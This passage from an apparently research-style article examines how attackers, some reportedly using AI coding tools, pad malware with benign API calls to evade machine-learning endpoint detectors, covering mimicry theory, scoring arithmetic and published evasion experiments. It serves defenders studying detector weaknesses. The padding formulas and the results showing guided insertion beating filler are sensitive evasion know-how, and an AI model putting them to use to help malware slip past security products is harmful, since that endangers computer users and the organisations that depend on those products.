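# Benign-looking API calls and LLM-written decoy code as a way to mislead machine-learning endpoint security

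## How endpoint security judges programs by their behaviour

Endpoint security software protects individual computers, such as laptops and servers, from malicious programs. Vendors once relied mainly on lists of known malware, but they now also use machine-learning models trained on large collections of malicious and benign programs. These models estimate how likely a new program is to be malicious. Some examine the contents of a file, while others examine behaviour, meaning what the program does when it runs. Much of that behaviour consists of API calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system or a library, for example to open a file or start a process. Software that records such activity, looks for attacks in it and can stop them is called endpoint detection and response (EDR).

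A program's behaviour is harder to disguise than its file. A ransomware author can scramble the code in many ways, but the program still has to overwrite the victim's documents. However, the author could surround the harmful API calls with harmless ones, so that the program resembles ordinary software and a behavioural detector misses it. Large language models make this concern more pressing because attackers can use them to produce plausible filler code with very little effort.

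Larsen (2026), of Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that groups with suspected ties to Russia already use AI coding tools to generate large amounts of decoy logic for the malware families CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Larsen describes this logic as helping the malware evade static controls, which examine a file without running it. Whether it also evades behavioural detection is a separate question that depends on what endpoint products record and how they use those records.

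### The path of an unknown program

Endpoint security products usually check a program, such as an e-mail attachment no vendor has seen before, with a chain of techniques, each of which passes on only the programs it cannot classify. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) reconstructed this pipeline from vendors' public documentation.

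The product checks blocklists and signatures first because these checks are quick and rarely wrong. It computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compares it with the hashes of known malware. It also searches the file for byte patterns typical of known families. If a new file matches nothing, static machine-learning models evaluate it. Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who presented Microsoft's models at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, list file size, header contents, the signing publisher and partial hashes among the static features.

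Static models can also use API names, so they can be confused with models that use behaviour traces. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a detector that takes "API call sequences" as its input, but it extracts them from the import table, the part of a Windows program file that lists the library functions the program may need. A trace is the sequence of actions recorded during one run of a program, so it can't be extracted from the file alone.

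According to Kaya and colleagues, these early stages are enough to classify most existing programs. If they can't classify the attachment, it runs as soon as the user opens it and, if it is malware, infects the computer immediately. The behavioural detector, the last line of defence, analyses the trace as the program runs. When it raises an alarm, the product may quarantine the program, delete files or alert an analyst. Because the early stages have already classified most programs, the behavioural detector receives a mix that is harder to classify than a random collection of malware.

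The records at this stage are the product's telemetry. Sysmon, a Windows monitoring component, provides an openly documented example. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*, it logs when a process starts, with its full command line and parent process. It also logs network connections, file creation and deletion, library loading, and changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Each entry includes the time and the process responsible. Microsoft stresses that no event indicates malice by itself and that analysts have to link events into chains.

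Telemetry also covers only some of what programs do. Sysmon leaves out network connections by default because there are so many of them. Trend Micro, another security vendor, collects file creation under its standard settings but file openings only in its hypersensitive mode. The traces that Kaya and colleagues obtained from a commercial vendor contain high-level actions on files, the registry, processes and mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate their work). All of this telemetry is much less detailed than a full log of API calls.

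Fuller logs usually come from a sandbox, an isolated machine for running a program and recording its behaviour. Most researchers use sandboxes to gather training data. Kaya and colleagues consider a sandbox run too slow for deciding whether a program may start on a user's computer, but vendors do run some suspicious files in cloud sandboxes. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes one such file, a new piece of ransomware posing as a Flash update, which a user in St. Petersburg downloaded in October 2017. Several models that used the file's metadata rated it as suspicious, but not with enough confidence to block it. Microsoft presents the outbreak as an example of what models trained on sandbox behaviour add to detection.

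### Why no single model decides

The documentation for Microsoft Defender Antivirus lists sixteen engines, some of which run on the user's computer and others in the cloud. One applies fixed rules to the behaviour of running processes. When that engine detects a suspicious sequence, cloud models can examine the whole process tree. Another engine scans the memory of running programs for code that was disguised in the file. Some of the models that judge files before they run are what Microsoft calls monotonic, meaning that adding features can never lower a file's malicious score.

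A stacked ensemble is a model that takes the outputs of other models as its inputs. Those outputs can differ widely. For one file in slides by Parikh and colleagues, three models gave scores between 0.06 and 0.08, which suggested the file was clean, and two gave no verdict. A model built on features devised by human researchers gave 0.99. Three ensembles then produced scores of 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91, and the highest was labelled malware.

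A decoy that lowers one model's output may still leave the final verdict unchanged, though models that share the same inputs can fail together. Kaya and colleagues had no access to proprietary pipelines and tested only the behavioural stage. An experiment of that kind measures how weak one component is, rather than how likely an attack is to succeed against a whole product.

### From a trace to a score

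A model takes numbers as input, so software first has to convert the trace. The simplest way is to count each type of call, so the trace open, read, read, write, close becomes one open, two reads, one write and one close. This loses the order of the calls, but a detector can keep some of it by counting short runs of consecutive calls, known as n-grams. In this example, the runs of length two are open–read, read–read, read–write and write–close. *SeqShield* (2026), a method for finding rootkits (malware that hides deep in the operating system), uses n-grams.

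*Malware Detection based on API Calls* (Merilehto, 2026) repeated earlier work on traces from about 330,000 malicious and 10,000 benign Windows programs. The traces covered 59 functions of one low-level Windows library, so counting the calls to each function gave 59 numbers per program. The data contained 2,540 different pairs of calls and 5,483 different triples. Merilehto classified the programs with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tried fourteen limits on trace length, from the first 50 calls to the first 100,000. Counts of single calls worked best at 2,500 calls, and longer traces brought no gain. These counts also slightly outperformed pairs and clearly outperformed triples, many of which are too rare to learn from.

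Neural networks can process the sequence of API calls directly. Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, use sandbox records that include each call's arguments as well as its name. For instance, when a program looks up a function's address in Windows, the record includes the library, the function's name and the memory addresses involved. Their method represents each API name as 32 numbers, with similar numbers for calls that appear in similar contexts, and adds more numbers for the arguments. They cut every trace to 1,024 calls, which worked best of the four lengths they tried.

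Three kinds of network then processed the result. A convolutional network slides a small filter along the sequence, so it responds to local patterns wherever they occur. Qu and colleagues describe one earlier design whose filter spans three consecutive calls. A long short-term memory network carries information forward from call to call, while a transformer relates every call to every other. The convolutional network did best, perhaps because malicious activity shows up in short local patterns. Qu and colleagues also found that their models often relied on memory addresses and handles (the references a program uses for open resources), which change from one run to the next. A model can therefore score well in a test by using features that have little to do with harmful behaviour.

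Whatever its design, the detector outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability of malware. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. The invented counts below show one detector at two different thresholds, tested on 200 malicious and 10,000 benign programs.

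| Threshold | Malicious programs flagged | True-positive rate | Benign programs flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 190 of 200 | 95% | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |

Raising the threshold prevents 200 false alarms but lets 30 more malicious programs through. Even at the higher threshold, 100 of the 260 alarms are false, because benign programs are much more common. If decoy activity lowers a program's score from 0.93 to 0.88, the program escapes detection at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.50. A lower score in an experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that any malware got through.

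Researchers often compare models' true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate. Kaya and colleagues use 1%, where models that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests catch far less on real computers. Commercial settings can be much stricter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a model that, at scores above 0.90, flags one in a million benign files.

The meaning of recall also depends on which class a study calls positive. Merilehto, like the original work, treats benign programs as the positive class, so the best model's recall of 83.4% means that it labelled about one benign program in six as malware. That false-alarm rate would make an endpoint product unusable. The model's accuracy was still 99.3% because about 97% of the collection was malicious.

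### Decoys that run and decoys that do not

Malware authors added useless code long before language models could write it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists the practice as junk code insertion, under *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025). The entry defines junk code as code that either does not run or does not change what the program does. Its examples include CORESHELL, which contains unused machine instructions, and ZeroT, whose authors put dummy API calls between the real instructions.

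For behavioural detection, the definition of decoy code has to distinguish inert code from executed code. Inert decoy code is in the file but never runs. It can change a static model's input and waste the time of an analyst who reads it, but it leaves no behavioural trace. Executed decoy code performs harmless actions that can enter the telemetry and become part of a behavioural model's input.

MITRE ATT&CK warns that junk code may hinder static analysis and suggests using behaviour-based detection instead. This advice is sound for inert code, which leaves the behavioural trace unchanged, but it needs qualifying for decoys that execute, because they alter the trace that behavioural detection relies on.

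A separate MITRE ATT&CK entry, *Delay Execution*, describes decoy calls that malware actually runs, a technique called API hammering. The malware makes large numbers of harmless calls to postpone its real work, and the calls may also overload an analysis system with junk data. The entry is good evidence that attackers run useless calls, but much weaker evidence that they do so to lower a model's score.

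### Misleading a model and corrupting its training

Decoys can also do harm either during a model's training or after its deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates the two. In evasion, the model is already deployed and fixed, and the attacker changes an input so that the model misjudges it. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training data, or tampers with the model itself, so that the finished model errs.

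Evasion helps the program that the attacker has altered, while successful poisoning may also make a detector misjudge programs that contain no decoys. These errors can include false alarms on legitimate software.

An attacker can attempt to poison a vendor's training data without access to its databases. Label flipping, in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, requires some control over the labelling, but clean-label poisoning requires control only over the examples. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label them. Attackers can also attempt poisoning through telemetry. Parikh and colleagues report that attackers sent Microsoft synthetic traffic designed to build a good reputation for a digital certificate, and that the team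 developed extra models to filter this traffic out of the training data.

### Three cases

Suppose a language model has padded a malicious PowerShell script with dozens of tidy functions that are never called. These functions are inert decoy code, and adding them is also attempted evasion if the author hopes to get past an existing static model. A behavioural model that takes only recorded actions receives the same input as it would without the padding. But endpoint products may also collect the text of scripts. Trend Micro gathers PowerShell script-block activity under its standard settings, and these records contain the code itself. The unused functions can therefore reach the vendor as text even though they never ran, and a model that takes this text as input is still exposed to them after the script has run.

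A program that reads a harmless file over and over before it does any damage is using an executed decoy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed a Zloader sample that does something similar. Four large functions delay the injection of the harmful payload, and if they do not finish, the sample looks like a benign program carrying out file operations. A sandbox that logs every API call records each read in such a loop, but security software on a user's computer may record few or none of them. Sysmon's documented events include file creation and deletion but no ordinary file read, and Trend Micro records file openings only in its most sensitive mode. Before applying a laboratory result to a product, a defender therefore has to check whether the product's sensors record the added calls.

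In the last case, a trace from a malicious program is labelled "benign" in a training set. The error affects the next model and leaves the deployed one unchanged, so it isn't evasion. It is poisoning if an adversary caused it and label noise, which is common, if not. Kaya and colleagues counted a test program as malware when more than five antivirus engines flagged it, and they acknowledge that raising or lowering this cut-off creates errors of one kind or the other. In their test set from real computers, 27.7% of the programs were borderline, meaning that at least one but fewer than twenty engines flagged them. A wrong label alone is therefore poor evidence of an attack. To call it poisoning, an investigator would need to know where the trace came from and how it got its label.

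## How added benign calls change a detector's score

Running decoy code helps an attacker only if the entries it adds to a trace lower the detector's score. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out when this is possible for an earlier kind of security software.

### The mimicry argument

An anomaly detector learns what a program normally does and raises an alarm when the program departs from it. In a design by the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, the detector records a program's calls to the operating system while no attack is under way and stores every run of six consecutive calls in a database. Later it counts the program's runs that are missing from the database. An attacker who takes over a mail program might make it open a file, listen on the network and start a new process in quick succession. Mail programs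 don't normally do this, so several of the runs would be missing from the database.

Such a detector checks only whether each run of six calls is in its database, so an attacker who knows the database can try to insert harmless calls between the harmful ones until every run matches. Wagner and Soto call this a mimicry attack. Let A be the set of traces that raise no alarm, and M the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when some trace belongs to both sets (A ∩ M ≠ ∅).

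Harmless calls make M much larger. Suppose the attack needs the calls m₁, m₂, …, mₖ in that order, and N is the set of calls that don't affect its success. M then includes every trace of the form N\* m₁ N\* m₂ N\* … mₖ N\*, where N\* means any number of calls from N, including none. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every call could belong to N. They also showed that a program can search for a trace that is in M and that the detector accepts. In their tests, the search took less than a second. Defenders can run the same search on their own detectors.

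Wagner and Soto tested an existing attack on a file-transfer server against a detector called pH, which they had trained on two days of large downloads. Their first search for a padded version that pH would accept found none, because the attack needed three calls that no normal sequence led to. Padding can separate harmful calls from each other but can't remove them. They then rewrote the attack by hand to do without those three calls, and the search found a version that pH would accept.

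Today's malware detectors output a score instead of counting unfamiliar runs, but the condition still holds if A is the set of traces that score below the threshold. The way a detector combines its evidence determines how easily added calls can move a trace into A.

### Averages, sums and windows

In an invented example, a detector gives each API call a weight, with higher weights for more suspicious calls, and averages the weights. Its alarm threshold is 0.10. A trace contains 100 calls. The first 80 have weight 0, and the last 20, which do the damage, have weight 1. The average is 20/100 = 0.20, so the detector raises an alarm.

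If the attacker adds n neutral calls, each with weight 0, the average becomes 20/(100 + n). With 100 added calls the average is exactly 0.10, which still reaches the threshold, and with 101 it falls below. The program does as much damage as before, but the harmful calls are a smaller share of the trace.

The detector may give a negative weight to calls that are typical of benign software. If n added calls each have weight −0.1, the average is (20 − 0.1n)/(100 + n). Fifty calls bring it to 15/150 = 0.10, so 51 are enough to bring it below 0.10.

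More generally, if the weights of a trace of L calls add up to S, the threshold is t and each added call has a weight w below t, the attacker needs

n > (S − tL) / (t − w).

Added calls can dilute the average without looking benign, as long as their weights are below the threshold. With a weight of 0.05, 201 calls would be enough. A trace ten times as long with the same mix of calls needs about ten times as many additions, so a count of added calls is hard to interpret without the length of the original trace.

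Other ways of combining the same weights give very different results.

| How the detector combines the weights | Threshold | Original score | Neutral calls needed to avoid an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole trace | 0.10 | 0.20 | 101, anywhere |
| Sum over the whole trace | 10 | 20 | No number is enough |
| Highest average of any 20 consecutive calls | 0.10 | 1.00 | 361, spread between the harmful calls |
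| Highest average of any 20 consecutive calls | 0.70 | 1.00 | 7, among the harmful calls |

Adding neutral calls doesn't change a summed score, but adding calls with negative weights lowers it. For example, 101 calls at −0.1 reduce the total from 20 to 9.9. Summing can also give long benign traces high scores. A program that makes 10,000 calls, 20 with weight 1 and the rest neutral, gets the same total as the malware. The defender can raise the threshold or give typical benign calls negative weights, but negative weights let an attacker lower the total by padding the trace with those calls.

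The window detector scores every stretch of 20 consecutive calls and keeps the highest score. Adding thousands of neutral calls before or after the harmful block doesn't change this score, because the block still fills one window. Only neutral calls placed between the harmful ones can lower it. At a threshold of 0.10, two harmful calls in the same window trigger an alarm, so to avoid one, the attacker has to put 19 neutral calls in each of the 19 gaps between harmful calls.

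However, the defender probably can't keep the threshold that low, because benign programs also have bursts of suspicious-looking activity. An installer that replaces old files might make 12 calls of weight 1 in a row, which gives its worst window a score of 0.60, although its average over 1,000 calls is only 0.012. To avoid flagging the installer, the defender raises the threshold to 0.70. An alarm now requires at least 14 harmful calls in one window. The attacker can keep every window at 13 or fewer by adding seven well-placed neutral calls, compared with 361 at the lower threshold.

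Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) describe a detector of this kind in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*. It split each trace into windows of 140 calls and flagged the whole program if any window was classified as malicious. This helps catch malware hidden inside a legitimate program, where the harmful calls are a tiny part of the trace. But their traces averaged about 100,000 calls, or more than 700 windows. If each window of a benign program had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about half of benign programs of that length. Long traces therefore require a higher threshold, even when no single burst looks as bad as the installer's.

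### When the model learns its own evidence

A neural network computes many internal signals, some pointing towards malware and others towards benign software, and combines them rather than giving each call one fixed weight. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that several standard malware detectors in effect add up these signals over all of a program's features. Benign additions can then cancel a malicious signal, or add enough benign evidence to outweigh the malicious evidence. The paper's features come from Android files rather than traces, but the same arithmetic applies to counts of calls.

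Taking the largest value of each signal, instead of the sum, prevents the cancellation. Herzog and colleagues compared the two designs under an attack that added code from benign apps. In the summing network, malware-indicating signals were active in 28% of apps before the attack and 13% after it. In the network that took the maximum, these signals didn't change. The attack still worked against that network because its benign-indicating signals became more active, from 63% to 71%, and its final layer lowered the score in response. A detector that preserves malicious evidence can therefore still be misled if a later stage lets benign evidence lower the score, which monotonic classifiers prevent by design.

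Detectors that analyse whole computers face the same problem. Many of them build a provenance graph, which links processes, files and network connections by the events between them. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues examined how such detectors summarise these graphs. StreamSpot adds up all the small pieces of the graph with equal weight, while Unicorn records how common each kind of piece is relative to the rest. Added benign activity makes the attack's pieces a tiny share of Unicorn's summary, just as neutral calls dilute the average in the example.

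An attacker can mislead a third system, ProvDetector, even though it keeps only the rarest paths through the graph (20 of them in Goyal and colleagues' tests) and ignores common activity. Some unusual paths still appear often enough in the training data for the model to classify them as benign. An attacker who reproduces one of these can fill the available places with copies and push the attack's own path out. A detector that looks only at the most suspicious part of a record needs to select that part by the same standard it uses for the verdict.

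### Position and truncation

In networks that process a sequence, the effect of a call also depends on its neighbours. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tarallo* that single API calls can't be strictly classified as malicious or benign. An added call may break up a pattern that the model associates with malware, or it may barely change the score.

Suppose a convolutional filter spans three calls and responds strongly to the sequence open, write, rename. A harmless call inserted between the write and the rename removes the match, but the same call ten places later does not. A detector that counts single calls would register one extra call in both cases. N-gram counts also depend on where the call is inserted, because the new call breaks up the n-grams that span that point. In the middle of a trace, it breaks one pair and creates two if the detector counts pairs, or breaks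 two triples and creates three if it counts triples.

In a long short-term memory network, an added benign call can change how the model processes every call after it. It also pushes each later call back one place. In Rosenberg and colleagues' set-up, this moves the last call in a window into the next window, which may split a revealing sequence between the two. Overlapping windows would reduce this problem but require more computation and create more chances of a false alarm.

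Many detectors accept only a fixed number of calls, so their software pads short traces and cuts long ones. Cutting can let neutral calls lower a summed score, which they otherwise would not change. If the summing detector from the example scores only the first 100 calls, 11 neutral calls at the start push 11 of the 20 harmful calls past the cut-off. The total falls from 20 to 9, below the threshold of 10.

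A later cut-off makes padding harder for the attacker and may reduce the detector's accuracy only slightly. In Merilehto's tests, counts of single calls worked almost as well on the first 100,000 calls as on the first 2,500. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.869 for the longer record and 0.872 for the shorter one. An attacker would have to add up to forty times as many calls to fill the longer record. With only the first 50 calls, F1 was 0.21, so a detector that decides very early has little information to use, even without decoys. These figures come from ordinary traces and don't measure resistance to padding.

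### Detectors that ignore order

The detector that Merilehto reproduced counts calls without regard to their order, partly because its designers wanted it to withstand reordering. Reordering does not change the counts of single calls if the software keeps the whole trace, but adding calls does. If the detector uses raw counts, extra file reads change only the number of file reads. If it uses each call's share of the trace, extra file reads also shrink every other share. When the software cuts traces at a fixed length, extra file reads can also lower the raw counts of other calls, because each call added before the cut-off pushes another one out.

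The effect of added calls also depends on the type of model. A linear model's score changes a little with every extra call. The decision trees in a random forest compare a count with a cut-off, so added calls may have no effect until the count crosses it. A small change in the trace can then change the score suddenly.

Other detectors record only whether a call occurs, so repeating it has no further effect. The number of possible changes is also limited by the number of call types, which was 314 in Rosenberg and colleagues' sandbox. But a single copy can be enough to mislead the detector if the model treats that type of call as a sign of benign software. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tested a static detector that uses the list of functions a file imports. Additions chosen by a trained model worked better than popular or random ones at every quantity tested, so the choice of additions mattered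 more than their number. Imported functions don't have to run, so this result also applies to inert decoys.

A detector that ignores the order of calls is harder to mislead by carefully placing added calls, but it also misses the local patterns that can separate an attack from a benign program making the same calls. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban argue that many evasion methods for provenance graphs rely on how frequent events are, and that these methods are less effective against detectors that also use the meaning, timing and context of events.

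### What an attacker still has to do

An attacker needs a working program that produces a low-scoring trace and still carries out the harmful actions. For this reason, Rosenberg, Digregorio, Goyal and their colleagues all let their simulated attackers add activity but not remove it. This restriction somewhat favors defenders, because an attacker may be able to reach the same goal with different calls, as Wagner and Soto's rewritten attack shows.

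The added calls must also be valid and must not interfere with the program's work. The detectors Wagner and Soto knew of in 2002 ignored whether a call succeeded, so a failed call was as good a decoy as a successful one. They advised defenders to record failures and error codes. Rosenberg and colleagues added only calls that succeed, in case a detector checked for failures. This took more work because each type of call needs its own valid inputs. A call that the model doesn't use doesn't help the attacker, even if the sensors record it.

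The same program can also behave differently each time it runs, which makes the attack harder. Digregorio and colleagues list several reasons, including network conditions, the timing of parallel tasks, other running programs and malware that lies dormant. Additions fitted to one trace may therefore fail on the next. In the averaging example, a run with 12 harmful calls out of 100 needs 21 neutral additions, while a run with 30 needs 201. An attacker who can't predict the run has to prepare for the worst case or accept some failures.

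A detector's scores for malware vary widely on real computers. Kaya and colleagues tested a model on malware traces from users' machines. Traces with at least one known indicator of compromise, such as a file or registry change linked to malware, scored 97% on average. The few traces without one averaged 52%, and benign programs averaged 13%. Some malware runs are therefore much closer to the detection threshold than others, even before anyone adds a decoy.

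Adding calls also leaves other evidence in place, if the product collects it. A detector that records only the names of calls can't distinguish opening a shared library from opening the password file, so Wagner and Soto recommended checking the arguments too. However, Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors that checked arguments ran four to ten times slower. The arguments must also be recorded in enough detail to be useful. When Rosenberg and colleagues extended their attack to a detector that used arguments, they found only several hundred distinct combinations of calls and arguments in 220 million recorded lines. A description that coarse leaves the attacker many acceptable combinations to choose from.

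Process ancestry, the chain of processes that led to an action, is harder to disguise. In a complete provenance graph, everything the attacker does can be traced back to the point of entry. Goyal and colleagues point out that detectors often lose this advantage by dividing the graph into small pieces. Unicorn's designers, for example, used connections of at most three steps. Harmless activity more than three steps from the point of entry looks the same as it would in a legitimate program.

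If a detector tracks which process is acting, decoys can raise its score instead of lowering it. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a system that learns what behaviour is normal for each kind of process, so benign activity that doesn't suit a process makes it more suspicious. The system's performance stayed stable under Goyal and colleagues' attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a detector that evaluates individual processes, files and events, probably because the inserted events didn't fit their surroundings. These results are good evidence that badly matched decoys can raise a score, but Goyal and colleagues designed their attack for other detectors, and an attacker who studied the new systems might choose better decoys.

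Extra file operations also don't hide network activity. Malware that takes orders from a server or sends stolen files to one still has to connect to that server. Rosenberg and colleagues' sandbox reports included network addresses, but they didn't use them because they wanted to study API calls alone. A product that uses both would still have the addresses as evidence after an attacker diluted the calls.

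### Why exposure is not a success rate

In principle, added benign calls most easily mislead detectors that average over a whole trace, let benign calls lower the score, or score only the beginning of a run. A few well-placed calls can also mislead networks that are sensitive to call order. Detectors that score a trace by its most suspicious window resist padding elsewhere in the trace, but if their threshold is high, calls added inside the harmful stretch can still bring the score below it. The safest detectors are those whose score no added call can lower, though this guarantee covers only the calls that reach the model. If the software truncates the trace first, added calls can still push the harmful ones out of the part the model receives.

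None of this shows how often an attack would succeed. The averaging detector's formula requires its weights, its threshold and the trace it will receive, and an outside attacker may know none of them. Even if a suitable trace exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and could approximate its database, while Goyal and colleagues let the attacker read the computer's logs. Real attackers may know less, and they may also have to get past a product's other checks.

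Wagner and Soto tested their hidden attack by passing its sequence of calls to a stricter variant of the pH detector, which accepted the whole sequence. They never built the attack into a working exploit. They had tested one attack on one server program, with one operating system and one detector, and they concluded that this was enough to establish a risk but not to measure its size.

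## Experiments that insert calls into malware traces

Since 2017, several groups have tried to measure the effect that Wagner and Soto showed was possible. They take malware that a detector catches, add harmless API calls to its trace and count how often the detector then accepts it. Researchers call the number of added calls the overhead and usually give it as a percentage of the original trace.

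The success rates depend heavily on whether researchers edit the recorded trace or the program itself. In a feature-space test, they edit the trace and pass it to the detector. In a problem-space test, they change the program, run it again and score the new trace. Editing a trace is easier because a trace can't crash and its original calls keep their order. Most of the success rates above 90% come from feature-space tests.

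### The first attack on recurrent networks

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, attacked six detectors. All were variants of the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is recurrent, meaning that it processes a trace one call at a time. In this black-box setting, the simulated attacker couldn't see the detector's design or internal numbers, but could submit traces and learn the verdicts. The attacker used these verdicts to train a substitute, a model that imitates the detector, and then trained another network to insert calls that misled the substitute. That network could add at most one call after each original call, so a trace could at most double in length.

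The detectors flagged between 91% and 94% of the malware in the test set before the attack, and between 0.5% and 12% after it. Hu and Tan had behaviour reports for only 180 programs, about 70% of them malware. They trained each detector on 54 programs, and the test set contained 36, roughly 25 of them malicious. One program would be about 4% of the malware in that test set, so a detection rate of 0.5% presumably comes from counting pieces of traces or averaging several runs.

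Hu and Tan edited traces but did not rebuild any programs. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) objected that arbitrary insertions could damage the malware, for example by ending it before it finished its task. A detector can still score a trace with such a call inserted, but no working malware could produce that trace.

### More data and working programs

Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the idea on a much larger scale. They collected 500,000 files, half of them malware, ran each for two minutes in a Windows 8.1 sandbox, and trained fourteen detectors on the traces. Their attacker also used a substitute model. The attacker didn't know the detector's design but did know which API calls the detector recorded and how it represented them.

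In tests on 18,000 malicious programs, the attack succeeded for 93% to 100% of the malware that the ten neural networks had detected, and for 99% against a random forest. The rate was only about 70% against each of three simpler models: a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the substitute, a recurrent network that imitated these three models less well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same three also did best in the group's next study, which used no substitute. However, they were the least accurate of the fourteen models on ordinary files, at 86% to 91%, so a defender who switched to one of them would gain some resistance but lose accuracy.

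Rosenberg and colleagues corrected the main weakness of Hu and Tan's work by checking that the malware still functioned. They rebuilt all 18,000 programs, ran them and found that each still made its original calls in the same order and with the same results. They also tested one WannaCry ransomware sample from start to finish. The LSTM detector detected the original but not the rebuilt version, which still encrypted files.

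However, Digregorio and colleagues later pointed out that the success rates for the full collection came from edited traces. The 2021 survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* also classes both this attack and Hu and Tan's as feature-space. The full attack did work on one ransomware sample, but one sample is too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

The 2017 paper reports a call overhead of 0.0017% for the LSTM detector, on traces that averaged about 100,000 calls. The group's next paper gives these figures as 0.017% and about 10,000 calls. Both versions come to roughly two added calls in an average trace. When Digregorio and colleagues ran the same method against a newer detector, it needed 202 added calls on average, so two calls is not a reliable estimate of what evasion usually takes.

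### Random calls and benign-looking calls

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) limited how often the attacker could query the detector. Building the earlier substitute had taken more than 2,000 queries, which a cloud service might notice or charge for. The new attacker had 200 queries, saw only the detector's verdict and inserted calls at random positions. It could lengthen a trace by at most 50%.

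The calls were either random or copied from sequences produced by a generative network trained on benign software. The benign-looking calls worked about twice as well as the random ones. Against the LSTM detector, random calls succeeded for 42% of the malware and benign-looking calls for 88%. With a less efficient search method, the rates were 21% and 44%. The paper also compares 21% for random calls with 89% for benign-looking ones, but that 21% matches the result of the less efficient search, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of benign-looking calls.

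Both studies also tested a hybrid detector, which combined the API calls with text strings from the file. The figures below are the shares of initially detected malware that then escaped detection.

| What the attacker changed | What the detector used | 2017 study | 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls only | API calls only | 96% | 90% |
| API calls only | API calls and strings | 46% | 24% |
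| API calls and strings | API calls and strings | 82% | 90% |

Decoy calls alone were much less effective when the detector had other evidence. This protection largely disappeared when the attacker changed that evidence too, so it depends on the attacker overlooking the other evidence or being unable to change it. Attackers can easily add strings to a file, so a defender would gain more from evidence that is harder to change, such as the network connections that the malware needs.

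### Mimicry against event graphs

In 2023, two groups studied mimicry against detectors that use provenance graphs. Goyal and colleagues attacked Unicorn and similar systems by adding activity. In *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues looked for the most conspicuous events in an attack and changed them while preserving its purpose. They trained four detectors on records from an average of 86 computers over 13 months, a more realistic background than a sandbox provides.

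Their attacker could therefore replace events as well as add them, much as Wagner and Soto had rewritten their attack by hand. Such attacks have since prompted new defences. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a detector designed to withstand manipulated graphs.

### How much better guided insertion works

Tarallo (Digregorio et al., DIMVA 2024) provides the most useful measurements for API traces. It tested random and guided insertion against the same detector, then rebuilt the malware and ran it again.

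The detector combined convolutional layers with an LSTM network and was trained on 2,000 malicious and 2,000 benign programs. In the feature-space test, the attacker had full access to the detector and used its internal signals to choose each added call and its position. Digregorio and colleagues first removed malware that the detector already missed, which left 2,708 samples from VirusShare, a public malware collection. The table gives the share of these samples that evaded detection at three limits on overhead.

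| Insertion method | Up to 20% added calls | Up to 50% | Up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27% | 37% | 70% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' 2017 method | 65% | 86% | 93% |
| Digregorio and colleagues' method | 97% | 98% | 99% |

A second dataset of 2,000 malicious programs gave similar results, with random insertion at 26%, 36% and 72%. The guided method added an average of 27 calls to each VirusShare trace, but half of the traces needed 12 or fewer. A small group of harder programs raised the average.

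Random insertion is the nearest available comparison for unguided filler, which is harmless code that a person or a language model writes without testing it against the detector. Neither method uses information about the detector to choose which calls to add or where to put them. The results suggest that such filler could hide some malware from a detector of this kind, but would be far less reliable than guided insertion. At a limit of 20%, guidance raised the success rate from about 25% to nearly 100%.

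However, real filler could do better or worse than these random calls. It could do better because plausible filler would resemble ordinary software, and benign-looking calls worked about twice as well as random ones in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2018 tests. It could do worse because filler written as complete functions would run in blocks and leave much of the harmful sequence intact between them, while random insertion scatters single calls through a trace and can break up many short patterns. Real filler would also have to run inside a working program, whereas these random calls existed only in edited records.

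The steep rise from 37% to 70% means that a result at one overhead is a poor guide to the result at another. Filler that doubles the length of a trace is outside the tested range.

### Running the changed malware again

For the problem-space test, Digregorio and colleagues ran each program five times in a Windows 7 sandbox, added the chosen calls and ran the new version five more times. They counted a run as a success only if the detector classified its new trace as benign. The attacker again had full access to the detector but could use fewer types of call, only those that the program already imported, that the sandbox recorded and that would not disrupt the program.

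They tried two ways of preparing for differences between runs. One fitted the added calls to the longest recorded trace. The other looked for a single set of added calls that worked on all the recorded traces.

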